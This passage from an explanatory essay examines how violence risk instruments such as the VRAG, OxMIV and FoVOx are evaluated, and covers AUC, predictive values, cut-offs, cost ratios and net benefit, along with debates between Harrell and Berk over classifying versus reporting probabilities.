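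Szmukler and colleagues also considered whether clinicians would do better with the rate for a group of categories, but doubted it because the rates are so imprecise. For the 60 men in categories 7 to 9, the 95% confidence interval ran from 11% to 33%. Rates for single categories are even less precise. In category 8, 3 of the 12 men (25%) had a violent reconviction, with an interval from about 5% to 57%. They expected further errors in new settings, because forecasts usually fit the original sample best. An instrument that the MacArthur Foundation tested on almost 1,000 general psychiatric patients had an AUC of 0.80 at first but only 0.63 in a new sample, or 0.70 after the researchers changed how they classified violence.

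Imprecision is just as much a problem for the PPV, whose interval at category 7 runs from 11% to 33%. Pooling the top three categories gives a more precise estimate than category 8 alone, but for a more mixed group.

The psychiatrists Large, Ryan and Nielssen (2010), in *Helpful and Unhelpful Risk Assessment Practices*, similarly criticised a study of another instrument, the Classification of Violence Risk, for reporting only an AUC and a correlation. They wrote that this AUC "hardly amounts to a prediction". They preferred the PPV because it depends on the base rate, and in their view nobody can judge how often a "high risk" rating will be right without knowing how common the outcome is. They wanted researchers to publish the AUC together with the PPV, the NPV, and the sensitivity and specificity at a recommended cut-off.

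Their examples were homicide by a person with schizophrenia, which is so rare that even a very accurate instrument would have a low PPV, and physical aggression in hospital, where a less accurate one could have a higher PPV. For instance, an instrument with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a PPV of just under 1% if one person in 1,000 has the outcome. Another with 70% sensitivity and specificity has a PPV of 50% if 30 people in 100 have the outcome. A clinician needs to know both PPVs, but anyone who used them to choose the better instrument would pick the less accurate one.

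Szmukler and colleagues describe a PPV of 0.20 as the test being wrong eight times out of ten. This is true only if a score in category 7 or above means "this man will be violent". If it means that about one in five such men will be reconvicted of violence, the forecast matches the result, since 48 of the 60 men were not reconvicted. Their practical point still holds, because a hospital that detains everyone at or above the cut-off treats all 60 men as if they will be violent.

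### Several statistics instead of one

More than half of the studies that test violence risk instruments report only the AUC, according to Singh. He recommends that researchers routinely report several statistics that together cover discrimination and calibration, and explain the limits of each. The statistics should also show separately how well the instrument identifies people at high risk and people at low risk. He warns that an AUC above 0.50 does not show that an instrument forecasts better than the base rate alone, and that adding a useful risk factor can move many people into the correct category but hardly change the AUC.

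Two of the statistics he describes are numbers of people. The number needed to detain is five for the VRAG at category 7. The number safely discharged is how many people below the cut-off a hospital could release before one of them was violent. It equals 1 / (1 − NPV) − 1. For the VRAG at category 7 it is 290/14, or about 21 men without a violent reconviction for each man with one.

These figures are easier to picture than an AUC, but they can make a decision look simpler than it is. The number needed to detain assumes that detention lasts for the whole follow-up, which was two years for the British patients. Singh adds that whether it is acceptable to detain five people unnecessarily to stop a sixth is a moral question rather than a statistical one.

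He also concedes that the PPV, the NPV and both of these numbers require a single cut-off, which many modern instruments do not have. He would prefer calibration measures that need no cut-off, and calls them overdue. He therefore argues for reporting other measures alongside the AUC, but supports dichotomising only with reservations.

### How three categories became two

The largest attempt to apply this approach is a meta-analysis by Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*. It covers nine instruments and 73 samples from 13 countries, with 24,847 people (the title gives 24,827). Of these, 23.7% offended over an average of about four years. The researchers needed two-by-two tables, which most studies had not published, so they requested more data on 174 studies and received it for 52. About 60% of the people in the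 final analysis came from samples with previously unpublished tables.

Most of the instruments sort people into low, moderate and high risk, so Fazel and colleagues had to decide where the moderate group belonged. In the main analysis they combined it with the high group, because clinicians mostly use the instruments to identify people at higher risk. The figures below come from that analysis.

| Outcome the instruments forecast | Samples | Median base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Median AUC | Median PPV | Median NPV |
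|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent offending | 30 | 32% | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 41% | 91% |
| Sexual offending | 20 | 17% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 23% | 93% |
| Any offending | 23 | 28% | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 52% | 76% |

Fazel and colleagues concluded that the instruments were good at identifying people at low risk, but that courts and hospitals should not base detention, sentencing or release on them alone. They noted that 59% of the people rated moderate or high by the violence instruments were not violent during the follow-up.

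The decision about the moderate group explains much of that figure. With a sensitivity of 0.92, a specificity of 0.36 and a base rate of 32%, about 73 people in every 100 are above the cut-off, but only 32 will be violent. Even an instrument that ranked everyone perfectly would have a PPV of no more than 32/73, or 44%, at a cut-off that low. The observed 41% is close to that maximum, so it is not a measure of how poorly the instruments pick out dangerous people.

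The bottom row of the table shows a similar effect. The instruments for any offending had the lowest AUC and the highest PPV. Their base rate was lower than the one for violence, so it cannot explain the high PPV, but the cut-off probably does. The instrument in 12 of the 23 samples was the PCL-R. It has no moderate category, and only people above its usual psychopathy cut-off of 30 counted as high risk. This smaller group had a higher rate of offending, but it included only 41% of those who offended.

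The VRAG counts show that the results depend heavily on how the middle group is handled. By the usual bands, categories 1 to 3 are low risk, 4 to 6 are moderate and 7 to 9 are high.

| Treatment of the 241 moderate men | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined with high | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Combined with low | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Left out | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

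Leaving out the moderate-risk men gives the most impressive results, but it excludes two-thirds of the patients, including 14 of the 26 who were violent. Fazel and colleagues tried all three approaches. When they left out the moderate group, the odds ratio for the violence instruments rose from 6.1 to 16.8. Clinicians cannot leave out their moderate-risk patients, so the higher odds ratio is of little use for judging how the instruments would perform in practice.

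Helmus and Babchishin reject diagnostic statistics, including the PPV and NPV, for risk scales. Singh, the second author of the meta-analysis, acknowledged within a year that these statistics are of limited use for instruments with more than two categories. In the meta-analysis itself, Fazel and colleagues followed guidance for reviews of diagnostic tests but cautioned that it is mostly inappropriate to compare risk instruments with diagnostic tools.

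Their finding about low risk is more secure. Of the people the violence instruments rated low risk, 91% were not violent, compared with 68% of people in a typical sample. The figures for sexual offending were 93% and 83%. But the cut-off was so low that only about a quarter of people were below it.

### What happens to people rated high risk

Two members of that team and two other researchers later looked only at people in the high-risk category and studied how often they are violent. They collected rates from 57 samples, using eight of the nine instruments. The median was 12.9% a year, but half of the samples had rates below 6.5% or above 19%. Across ten VRAG samples, the rate ranged from 6.5% to 75% a year.

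The method partly explains the most extreme figures. The researchers divided each rate by the length of the follow-up, which ranged from less than a month to 16 years. If 10% of the patients on a ward are violent within one month, this calculation gives 120% a year, which the researchers capped at 100%. But short follow-ups are unlikely to explain all of the variation. The rates also depended on how violent the people not rated high risk were. Each extra percentage point in that group's violence rate raised the odds of violence in the high-risk group by 7%, so a difference of ten points roughly doubles the odds.

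The type of instrument also mattered. People rated high risk by a scored instrument such as the VRAG had 25% lower odds of violence than people rated high risk by clinicians using an instrument such as the HCR-20. The researchers thought this was probably because they had set a lower cut-off for "high risk" on the scored instruments. They did not think the clinicians were more accurate, because other studies had found the two approaches about equally good.

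They concluded that nobody can reliably attach a fixed probability to a high-risk rating without knowing the local base rate, and asked whether practitioners who cannot estimate that rate should use the category at all. This supports the psychiatrists' complaint that an AUC leaves out what a clinician needs, but it also weakens the case for reporting results at a stated cut-off, because a PPV from one hospital may be badly wrong in another with a different base rate.

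### Is the PPV about the instrument or the base rate?

Researchers at Zurich's cantonal corrections service have since calculated how much the PPV of four common instruments depends on the base rate. The instruments were Static-99R, the VRAG, the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA), which forecasts violence against a partner, and the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which forecasts any offence. The researchers found 102 studies covering 92,720 people in total. The median AUCs were all between 0.68 and 0.71, but only 24 studies gave enough information to fill in a two-by-two table.

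They used those 24 to estimate an average sensitivity and false-positive rate for each instrument. They then worked out the PPV at the lowest and highest base rates they could find in recent statistics and studies from North America, Western Europe and Australia. The last column of the table is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a score above the cut-off multiplies the odds of reoffending.

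| Instrument | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV at lowest base rate | PPV at highest base rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSI-R | 0.64 | 0.43 | 36% (base rate 27%) | 63% (base rate 53%) | 1.5 |
| ODARA | 0.82 | 0.39 | 24% (base rate 13%) | 64% (base rate 46%) | 2.1 |
| VRAG | 0.62 | 0.30 | 23% (base rate 13%) | 35% (base rate 21%) | 2.0 |
| Static-99R | 0.46 | 0.14 | 6% (base rate 2%) | 33% (base rate 13%) | 3.4 |

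The Zurich researchers reached a similar conclusion to Szmukler and colleagues. They argued that an AUC alone has limited practical use and that anyone who reports a risk assessment should explain the PPV. The VRAG's PPV, for example, would be 48% at the 31% base rate of its development sample, about twice its PPV at a base rate of 13%. A user who assumed that the older base rate still applied would greatly overestimate the risk.

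But the table also supports Helmus and Babchishin's reply that such statistics often reveal more about the base rate than about the instrument. The PPVs follow the base rates closely. Static-99R has the lowest PPVs because sexual reconviction is rare, yet a score above its cut-off raises the odds of reoffending the most. The LSI-R has some of the highest PPVs and raises the odds the least. (The estimate for Static-99R is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from 3% to 42%.)

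The likelihood ratios do not rank the instruments fairly either, because they depend on the cut-offs, which differed between studies. Three studies of the LSI-R used cut-offs of 19, 23 and 28, and the other two gave none. Across the four instruments, 7 of the 24 studies did not report a cut-off. An average sensitivity from studies like these may not apply to any cut-off that a probation officer could use. The Zurich researchers call this a major limitation. They also had to assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes, which Singh and others doubt.

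So the reply is a good objection to using the PPV to grade instruments or to compare studies from different populations, but it doesn't justify leaving the PPV out. Where only 2% of men are reconvicted of a sexual offence, a probation officer needs to know that about 94% of the men above the Static-99R cut-off will not be. Printing the base rate beside the PPV removes most of the danger of misreading it. A reader who sees a PPV of 6% beside a base rate of 2%, and a PPV of 63% beside a base rate of 53%, can tell that the first instrument has separated people more sharply, even though its PPV is far lower.

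Even then, a single PPV describes only one cut-off. It is better to publish the number of people with and without the outcome at every score or category. Snowden and colleagues did this, so Szmukler and colleagues could calculate PPVs for the VRAG at every cut-off. Readers can also work out the AUC and the rate in each category from the same table, so researchers who prefer different statistics can all use it. Few studies report enough data for this. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, judged the evidence on current instruments to be mixed. Most of the studies they reviewed gave an AUC but no calibration, sensitivity or specificity.

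### Tools that give a probability and a cut-off

An Oxford research group that includes Seena Fazel has since developed several tools that calculate a percentage risk, and it usually also tests them at stated cut-offs. One of them, the Oxford Mental Illness and Violence tool (OxMIV), uses 16 facts, such as age, previous violent crime and drug misuse, to estimate the chance that a person with a severe mental illness will be violent within 12 months.

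Whiting, Mallett and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis*, tested OxMIV on the records of 1,145 people whom two English services had assessed for early psychosis. Within a year, 131 of them (11%) had been violent, according to police or health records. The AUC was 0.75, but the percentages OxMIV originally gave were far too low. Their sum was only 18% of the number of violent outcomes that occurred. The main reason was that OxMIV's developers had counted convictions in Sweden, where the base rate was 1%, while the English study used a broader definition of violence. Whiting and colleagues corrected the total by changing one constant in the formula, which multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor and so left the AUC unchanged. A reader who saw only the AUC would not have known that the percentages needed correcting.

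They then tested the corrected tool at a 10% cut-off and compared it with the judgements clinicians had written in the notes at the time.

| | OxMIV at 10% | Clinicians' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people flagged | about 38% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 40% |
| Specificity | 66% | 89% |
| PPV | 22% | 31% |
| NPV | 95% | 92% |

OxMIV had higher sensitivity than the clinicians but lower PPV. It flagged roughly 40 more of the people who became violent, along with roughly 230 more who did not. This comparison doesn't show which was more accurate, because the clinicians in effect used a much higher cut-off. Mossman criticised the two-by-two tables of the early 1990s for mixing accuracy and threshold in the same way. A fairer test would raise OxMIV's cut-off until it also flagged 15% of people, then compare how many of the people who became violent each had flagged.

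Whiting and colleagues argue that any action linked to the tool must be harmless, such as help with drug misuse or housing, because only about one in five people above the cut-off became violent. This proportion, the PPV, helps readers judge what kind of response a flag can justify.

A tool can report both a percentage and a category based on a cut-off. OxMIV, for example, gives the percentage and a label of "low" or "increased" risk. In *Use of a violence risk prediction tool (Oxford Mental Illness and Violence)*, Whiting, Glogowska and colleagues (2026) followed the introduction of OxMIV in two English services, where staff used it 141 times in a year. They interviewed 20 clinicians, who typically used the label and the percentage together. Several found the percentage more informative because it showed how much two patients' risks differed.

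Two related tools, OxRec and OxMore, are for people in the criminal justice system. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (2023) tested OxRec on 1,770 people. OxRec also needed recalibrating for England, and then performed well. OxMore updates the forecast for people serving community sentences. *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences* (2025) reports that tools designed for a single assessment increasingly overestimate risk when staff use them for monitoring. With such tools, a fixed cut-off would leave too many people classed as high risk after a long period without offending.

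The clearest evidence for reporting results at a cut-off comes from a Swedish test of FoVOx, a risk assessment tool for patients leaving forensic psychiatric care. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (Sivak, Forsman and colleagues, 2026) applied FoVOx to 767 patients discharged between 2014 and 2023 and reported its performance at two thresholds set in advance, forecast risks of 5% and 20%.

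| Follow-up | AUC | Sensitivity / specificity at 5% | Sensitivity / specificity at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.57 | 0.02 / 0.99 |
| 24 months | 0.71 | 0.90 / 0.35 | 0.22 / 0.93 |

If a hospital had reserved extra supervision for patients with a 12-month forecast above 20%, it would have missed 98% of those who committed a violent offence within a year. A reader could not infer this from the AUC of 0.69. The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated. Most patients had a forecast below 10% and very few had one above 20%, so most of the violence came from the many patients with a fairly low individual risk. Sivak and colleagues attribute the pattern to this spread of risk, not to misclassification.

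Fazel co-wrote the FoVOx study, whose advice differs in emphasis from that of the 2012 meta-analysis. Sivak and colleagues recommend giving clinicians and courts the percentage, because bands such as "low" and "high" hide differences in risk and mean different things to different readers. They also urge caution with the PPV and NPV, which depend on the base rate, the threshold and the size of the groups. They still publish results at both thresholds, alongside the AUC and calibration.

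## The cost of errors that every cut-off implies

A hospital that gave extra supervision to every patient with a forecast risk of 5% or more would accept up to 19 unnecessary interventions for each patient who would have been violent. At 20%, the higher of the two thresholds in the FoVOx study, it would accept up to four. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to supervise someone needlessly compared with failing to supervise someone who becomes violent. Anyone who sets a cut-off makes that judgement, often without noticing, and the answer cannot be determined from data on patients.

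### From costs to a risk threshold

Suppose that a hospital can either supervise a discharged patient closely or leave him alone, and that supervision would prevent any violence. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (supervising a patient who would not have been violent) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (leaving alone a patient who becomes violent). Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

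If the man's chance of violence is *p*, supervising him has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and leaving him alone has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Supervision is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the risk threshold, the probability of the outcome above which a decision-maker thinks action is justified. It depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If missing a violent man is nine times as bad as supervising a harmless one, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Among ten men who each have a 10% risk, the hospital expects one to be violent, and the benefit of supervising him balances the burden of supervising the other nine. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

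Correct decisions usually have costs too. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) allow for this by replacing C_FN, the cost of a false negative, with that cost minus the cost of a true positive. The difference is the benefit of acting when action is needed. Their example, ADNEX, estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure cost as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe harm, and put it at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a treated cancer and 5 for unnecessary surgery. The benefit of treating a cancer is therefore 80, and the threshold for surgery is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

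This correction could be large for violence, because supervision often fails to prevent it. If supervision prevented only half of the violence, the benefit of supervising a violent man in the example above would fall from 9 to 4.5, and the threshold would rise from 10% to 18%. A sensible cut-off therefore depends on evidence about the intervention as well as on values.

### Letting the data choose

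Researchers often avoid the question of how to weigh the two kinds of error by choosing the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Subtracting one from that sum gives the Youden index, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950. He wrote that the index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. Smits (2010) shows in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that this is true only when half the population has the outcome.

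In the VRAG data, each violent man above the cut-off adds 1/26 to sensitivity, and each non-violent man above it takes 1/338 off specificity. Since 338 / 26 = 13, maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity means counting one missed violent man as 13 false alarms. With this ratio, the cost formula gives a risk threshold of 1 / (1 + 13), or 7.1%, which is the base rate.

In any sample, lowering the cut-off to include another category raises the sum only if that category's rate of violence is above the base rate. The rate is 11.3% in category 6 and 2.6% in category 5, so the sum is highest with a cut-off at 6.

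A ratio of 13 to 1 may be reasonable, but nobody chose it. It depends on how many men were reconvicted, which depends on how long the researchers followed them. In Snowden and colleagues' five-year figures, 30 of 231 men had a violent reconviction, a base rate of 13%. The Youden index again selects category 6, but it now implies that one missed violent man is as bad as 6.7 false alarms, although the violence is no less serious. Smits gives the example of lung cancer, which is more common in men, and finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who considers a missed cancer worse in one sex than in the other.

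Smits does accept the Youden index in some settings. When a disease is rare, a health service may use a cheap screening test that leads only to a visit to the doctor, so missing a case is much worse than a false alarm. When a disease is common and a positive result leads to invasive treatment, false alarms matter more. The index happens to suit both cases because it gives missed cases more weight the rarer the condition is. But violence can be rare and a high score can still lead to detention, in which case the index gives false alarms little weight even though they do serious harm.

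Maximising the share of correct classifications also implies a cost ratio. It makes the two errors equally bad, so with accurate forecasts the threshold is 50%. No VRAG category reaches that rate, which is why predicting that nobody will be violent beats every cut-off on accuracy. Wynants and colleagues compared several ways of setting the threshold for ADNEX:

| How the threshold was chosen | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
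|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of the errors | 6% | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Fewest misclassifications | 31% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Share of women with cancer | 41% | 0.83 | 0.88 |

A surgeon who used the last threshold, the one the Youden index implies, would miss 17% of the cancers instead of 2%. The second threshold is 31% rather than 50% only because 31% was the best threshold in that data set. Wynants and colleagues warn that another sample from the same population could give a different one.

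### Net benefit in the VRAG data

Once a decision-maker has a risk threshold, *t*, net benefit measures how well a cut-off serves it:

Net benefit = true positives − false positives × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The fraction *t* / (1 − *t*) is the odds of the risk threshold. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel one true positive. Researchers usually divide the result by the number of people, but whole counts are easier to follow here. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero. These are the results for the 364 British patients:

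| Cut-off | Threshold 7.1% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 15% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or above | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | **1.0** |
| 7 or above | 8.3 | 6.7 | **3.5** | 0.0 |
| 6 or above | **11.8** | **7.8** | 0.0 | −8.8 |
| 5 or above | 8.1 | 1.4 | −11.2 | −25.5 |
| Everyone | 0.0 | −11.6 | −33.6 | −58.5 |

At a 10% threshold, a cut-off at category 6 gives 21 − 119/9 = 7.8, which is equivalent to finding 7.8 violent men with no false positives. A cut-off at category 7 gives 6.7. At 15% the best cut-off moves to category 7, and at 20% to category 8. A hospital with a 20% threshold that used category 6 would do worse than if it had scored no one.

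We can also start from a cut-off and work out the values that would justify it. Lowering the cut-off from 7 to 6 adds 7.9 false positives for each extra true positive, so the change is justified only for someone willing to accept that many false positives to gain one true positive.

| False positives accepted per true positive | Risk threshold | Best VRAG cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | Above 25% | Flag nobody |
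| 3 to 4.5 | 18% to 25% | Category 8 |
| 4.5 to 7.9 | 11% to 18% | Category 7 |
| 7.9 to 31 | 3% to 11% | Category 6 |
| More than 31 | Below 3% | Category 4 |

The cut-off at category 7 that Szmukler and colleagues used is the best choice for someone who thinks missing a violent man is between 4.5 and 7.9 times as bad as a false alarm, and for nobody else. Category 5 is never the best cut-off in these data, because its rate of violence is lower than that of category 4. Anyone prepared to include the men in category 5 should include those in category 4 as well. (With so few violent men, all of these boundaries are approximate.)

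The ranges are wide, so a hospital does not have to agree on an exact ratio. Smits suggests that it is enough to know which error is more important to avoid. That is too optimistic for the VRAG, because every row of the table is compatible with the view that missing a violent man is worse than a false alarm.

A risk threshold is also useful only if the forecasts are reasonably accurate. The VRAG's developers published a seven-year rate of 12% for category 3, so a hospital that trusted their figures and had a 10% threshold would flag everyone from category 3 upwards. In the British five-year data, it would flag 217 of the 231 men, for a net benefit of 9.2. The observed five-year rates pass 10% only at category 6, and a cut-off there flags 80 men, for a net benefit of 15.6. Compared with that cut-off, following the published rates would have added 8 true positives and 129 false positives.

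People who accept all of this may still disagree about the threshold. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) report that clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%. Clinicians who choose 5% accept 19 false positives per true positive, while those who choose 40% accept only 1.5. Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds, as a decision curve, so that readers can find the result for their own threshold and researchers do not have to choose one for everybody.

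### Harrell's case against classifying

Harrell, whose simulation showed how classification accuracy can mislead researchers, also argues in *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017) that a forecast of "high risk" or "low risk" combines a prediction with a decision. In his words, it "usurps the decision maker in specifying costs of wrong decisions". He wants the weather service to give him the chance of rain rather than announce that it will rain, so that he can decide for himself whether that chance justifies the slight nuisance of carrying an umbrella.

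The same forecast can justify one action and not another. A 15% risk of violence might be enough reason to offer a man help with housing, but not to keep him locked up. A probation service and a parole board could both use the 15% figure, but a "high risk" label based on the probation service's threshold would mislead the parole board.

Doctors often reply to Harrell that they eventually have to make a yes-or-no decision. He answers that when the probability is in the middle, the best decision is often to get more information. Many other decisions are reversible, as when a doctor starts a drug at a low dose and adjusts it later. If a choice between two options is unavoidable, he thinks the person treating the patient should make it at the time, knowing the consequences. A probability also shows how likely that choice is to be wrong, which is 10% if a hospital discharges a man with a 10% risk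 of violence.

Harrell would use classification only for problems where the answer is nearly certain, such as recognising printed letters. Reoffending is much harder to predict, since two people with identical records often have different outcomes.

Wynants and colleagues reject as myths the claims that risk groups are more useful than graded predictions, that a statistician can calculate the best threshold from the data, and that the threshold is part of the model. They cite American guidelines on preventing heart disease to show that a threshold can change while the model stays the same. One set lowered the treatment threshold in 2013, and a later set from another body raised it.

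They make an exception for emergencies and other situations that require efficient triage, where staff have little time to deliberate and risk groups tied to recommended actions make decisions easier. Some criminal justice decisions are like this. *Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence* (Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, 2016) describes magistrates who must decide soon after an arrest whether to release someone, often quickly and with little information.

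Leaving decision-makers to weigh the two kinds of error does not guarantee that they will. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, observes that most justice systems take no explicit position on which error is worse, or by how much. He also describes an incentive to intervene too often, because the harm of unnecessary intervention is spread over many separate people, while one serious crime by someone the system left alone can distress a whole community. Two magistrates who both see a 15% risk may treat the defendant quite differently, and neither has to explain how much worse they considered one error than the other.

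### An agreed ratio: forecasting murder in Philadelphia

Richard Berk, a criminologist and statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, takes the opposite approach to Harrell. He asks officials how much worse one error is than the other, then builds that ratio into an algorithm that outputs categories. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport* (Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) defends this approach by arguing that the ratio is a policy choice. If the people who will use the forecasts do not set the ratio, the algorithm still applies one, which may conflict with their preferences and even with common sense. For instance, *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) points out that researchers who accept the default settings of ordinary logistic regression software are accepting a ratio of 1 to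 1.

The best-documented example comes from Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department, whose officers typically supervised 150 to 200 people each. The department wanted to identify people likely to kill so that a special unit could give them more attention. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) used more than 66,000 cases that began between January 2002 and June 2004. The outcome was a charge of homicide or attempted homicide within two years, which occurred in about 1% of cases.

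The researchers spoke several times with officials about the costs of errors. The officials thought missing a future killer would be very costly. False positives did not especially trouble them, because the main cost would be additional services, which might be a good idea anyway. When the researchers pressed them for a number, they generally agreed that a false negative was about ten times as costly as a false positive.

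The algorithm was a random forest, which combines the votes of several hundred decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the cases. To build in the ratio, the researchers changed the proportions of future killers and other people in those samples. They adjusted the proportions by trial and error until there were roughly ten false positives for every false negative. They trained the forest on 30,000 cases and tested it on the rest:

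| | Charged with homicide or attempted homicide | Not charged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 147 | 2,193 | 2,340 |
| Not flagged | 198 | 30,652 | 30,850 |
| Total | 345 | 32,845 | 33,190 |

The sensitivity was 43% and the PPV 6.3%, about six times the base rate. (Berk and colleagues describe an eightfold improvement, based on the slightly better results in the training data.) With the same predictors, logistic regression flagged only two of the 30,000 people in the training data. The regression probably used the usual 50% threshold, and when only 1% of people have the outcome, almost nobody's risk reaches 50%, however well the regression ranks them. The comparison is therefore probably weak evidence for Berk and colleagues' conclusion that the random forest was much better at forecasting.

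The forecasts also do not match the cut-off that the cost formula gives for the officials' ratio. With a ratio of 10 to 1, the department should act when the risk is above 1/11, or 9.1%, but the people it would have flagged had an average risk of 6.3%. If each false positive counts as 1 and each false negative as 10, the errors in the table add up to 2,193 + 1,980 = 4,173. Flagging nobody would have missed all 345 people, for a total of 3,450. By the officials' own ratio, the department would have done better flagging nobody than using the forecasts, although a stricter cut-off might have been better than either.

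The discrepancy arises because the researchers matched the ratio to the total numbers of false positives and false negatives. The cost formula instead concerns how many extra false positives the department accepts, at the cut-off, to find one more true positive. The two ratios can differ widely. At VRAG category 7, there are 48 false positives and 14 false negatives, a ratio of 3.4 to 1, but that cut-off suits someone whose cost ratio is between 4.5 and 7.9.

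The Philadelphia programme could still be justified. There were 15 false positives for each true positive, so flagging these people was better than flagging nobody if missing a killer was more than 15 times as bad as giving someone unnecessary help from a probation officer. Many people would put the ratio much higher. But the calculation assumes that the help always prevents the killing. If it prevented one killing in five, the ratio would have to be about 75 to 1. Berk and colleagues had no evidence yet on whether the help prevented killings, and proposed a randomised trial to find out.

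### Does stating the ratio answer the criticism?

Berk's method answers part of the criticism. The Philadelphia officials knew they were making a choice, and because Berk and colleagues published both the ratio and the counts, anyone can check whether the two agree. A study that adopts the Youden cut-off gives readers no ratio to dispute. Berk and colleagues also tried other ratios, and the officials had no misgivings about the results between 7 to 1 and 12 to 1.

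Even a ratio that is stated openly reflects the judgement of a particular group. In Philadelphia, that group was the department's administrators. Russell thinks such decisions need the views of front-line workers and affected communities as well as leaders. The people whom the algorithm flags, and the neighbours of those it misses, might well choose different ratios.

Harrell's objection is strongest when forecasts are put to a new use. The officials tolerated false positives because the people flagged were assigned to officers with fewer than 20 cases each and given access to therapy and job training. Berk and colleagues report that Philadelphia judges then asked for the homicide forecasts to help them decide on bail. For a defendant awaiting trial, a false positive could mean jail. A ratio agreed for extra services cannot justify that risk, and a judge who sees only "flagged" cannot apply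 a stricter threshold, as they could with a calibrated probability.

Later studies in the same field use different ratios for different decisions. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) treats missing someone who is later arrested for a violent crime as eight times worse than flagging someone who is not, which implies a threshold of 11%. The 2014 work on missed court appearances treats a false positive as twice as bad as a false negative, so its threshold is 67%. The researchers offered both ratios as illustrations and considered them broadly consistent with the preferences of the people involved. The ratios support Berk's view that weighting both errors equally is a poor default, and Harrell's view that no single classification can serve every purpose.

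Publishing a ratio in a statistics journal also does little to help a magistrate who never sees it. Berk, Sorenson and Barnes analysed more than 28,000 domestic violence cases and sorted people into three forecast groups: a new domestic violence arrest involving injury, one without injury, and no such arrest. About 20% of those released were arrested again for domestic violence within two years, compared with about 10% of those for whom the algorithm forecast no arrest. In their summary for general readers, they explain that the algorithm requires stronger evidence to classify someone as a good risk than as a bad one, because many people think releasing a violent offender is far worse than detaining a harmless one. They do not give the ratio there. A magistrate who relied on the summary would know that the forecasts are weighted towards caution, but not whether they are more cautious than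 the magistrate would be.

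## Whether the AUC hides the choice of cut-off

The AUC covers every possible cut-off without specifying one, and Mossman recommended ROC analysis partly for that reason. But someone who sees only an AUC cannot tell what ratio of errors a chosen cut-off produces, and neither can a magistrate who sees only the label "high risk". An agency that adopts an instrument will use only one or two cut-offs, and the AUC can be a poor guide to results at those points. Some critics go further and argue that anyone who compares instruments by AUC is unknowingly assuming particular weights for false positives and false negatives.

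### Equal AUCs, different results

Suppose two instruments rank the same ten prisoners, five of whom later reoffend (R). The rankings come from examples in *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023).

| Rank, highest risk first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument A | R | R | R | – | – | R | R | – | – | – |
| Instrument B | R | – | R | R | R | R | – | – | – | – |

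Each instrument ranks the reoffender higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so both have an AUC of 0.84. If the prison has three places on an intensive programme and assigns them by Instrument A's ranking, all three go to future reoffenders. With Instrument B's ranking, only two do. With six places, A's ranking picks out four of the five reoffenders and B's picks out all five. Their ROC curves cross, with A's higher on the left of the graph, where the prison flags few people, and B's higher further right.

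If the prison can choose any number of places, the better instrument depends on how bad each kind of error is. Instrument A can flag three of the five reoffenders with no false positives, while Instrument B can flag all five with one false positive. Instrument A is therefore better only for someone who thinks one false positive is worse than two missed reoffenders, which means a risk threshold above 67%. The AUC is the same for both instruments and does not reflect this trade-off.

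Crossing curves are common. In *Measuring classifier performance* (2009), the statistician David Hand explains that researchers mostly compare similar methods, often small refinements of one method, so one curve is unlikely to be higher everywhere. He cites a comparison of several methods on ten data sets, which found only one data set where a single method had the best curve throughout. When one curve lies above another everywhere, the instrument with the larger AUC is at least as good at every cut-off, so comparing AUCs is safe.

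### Hand's argument about error costs

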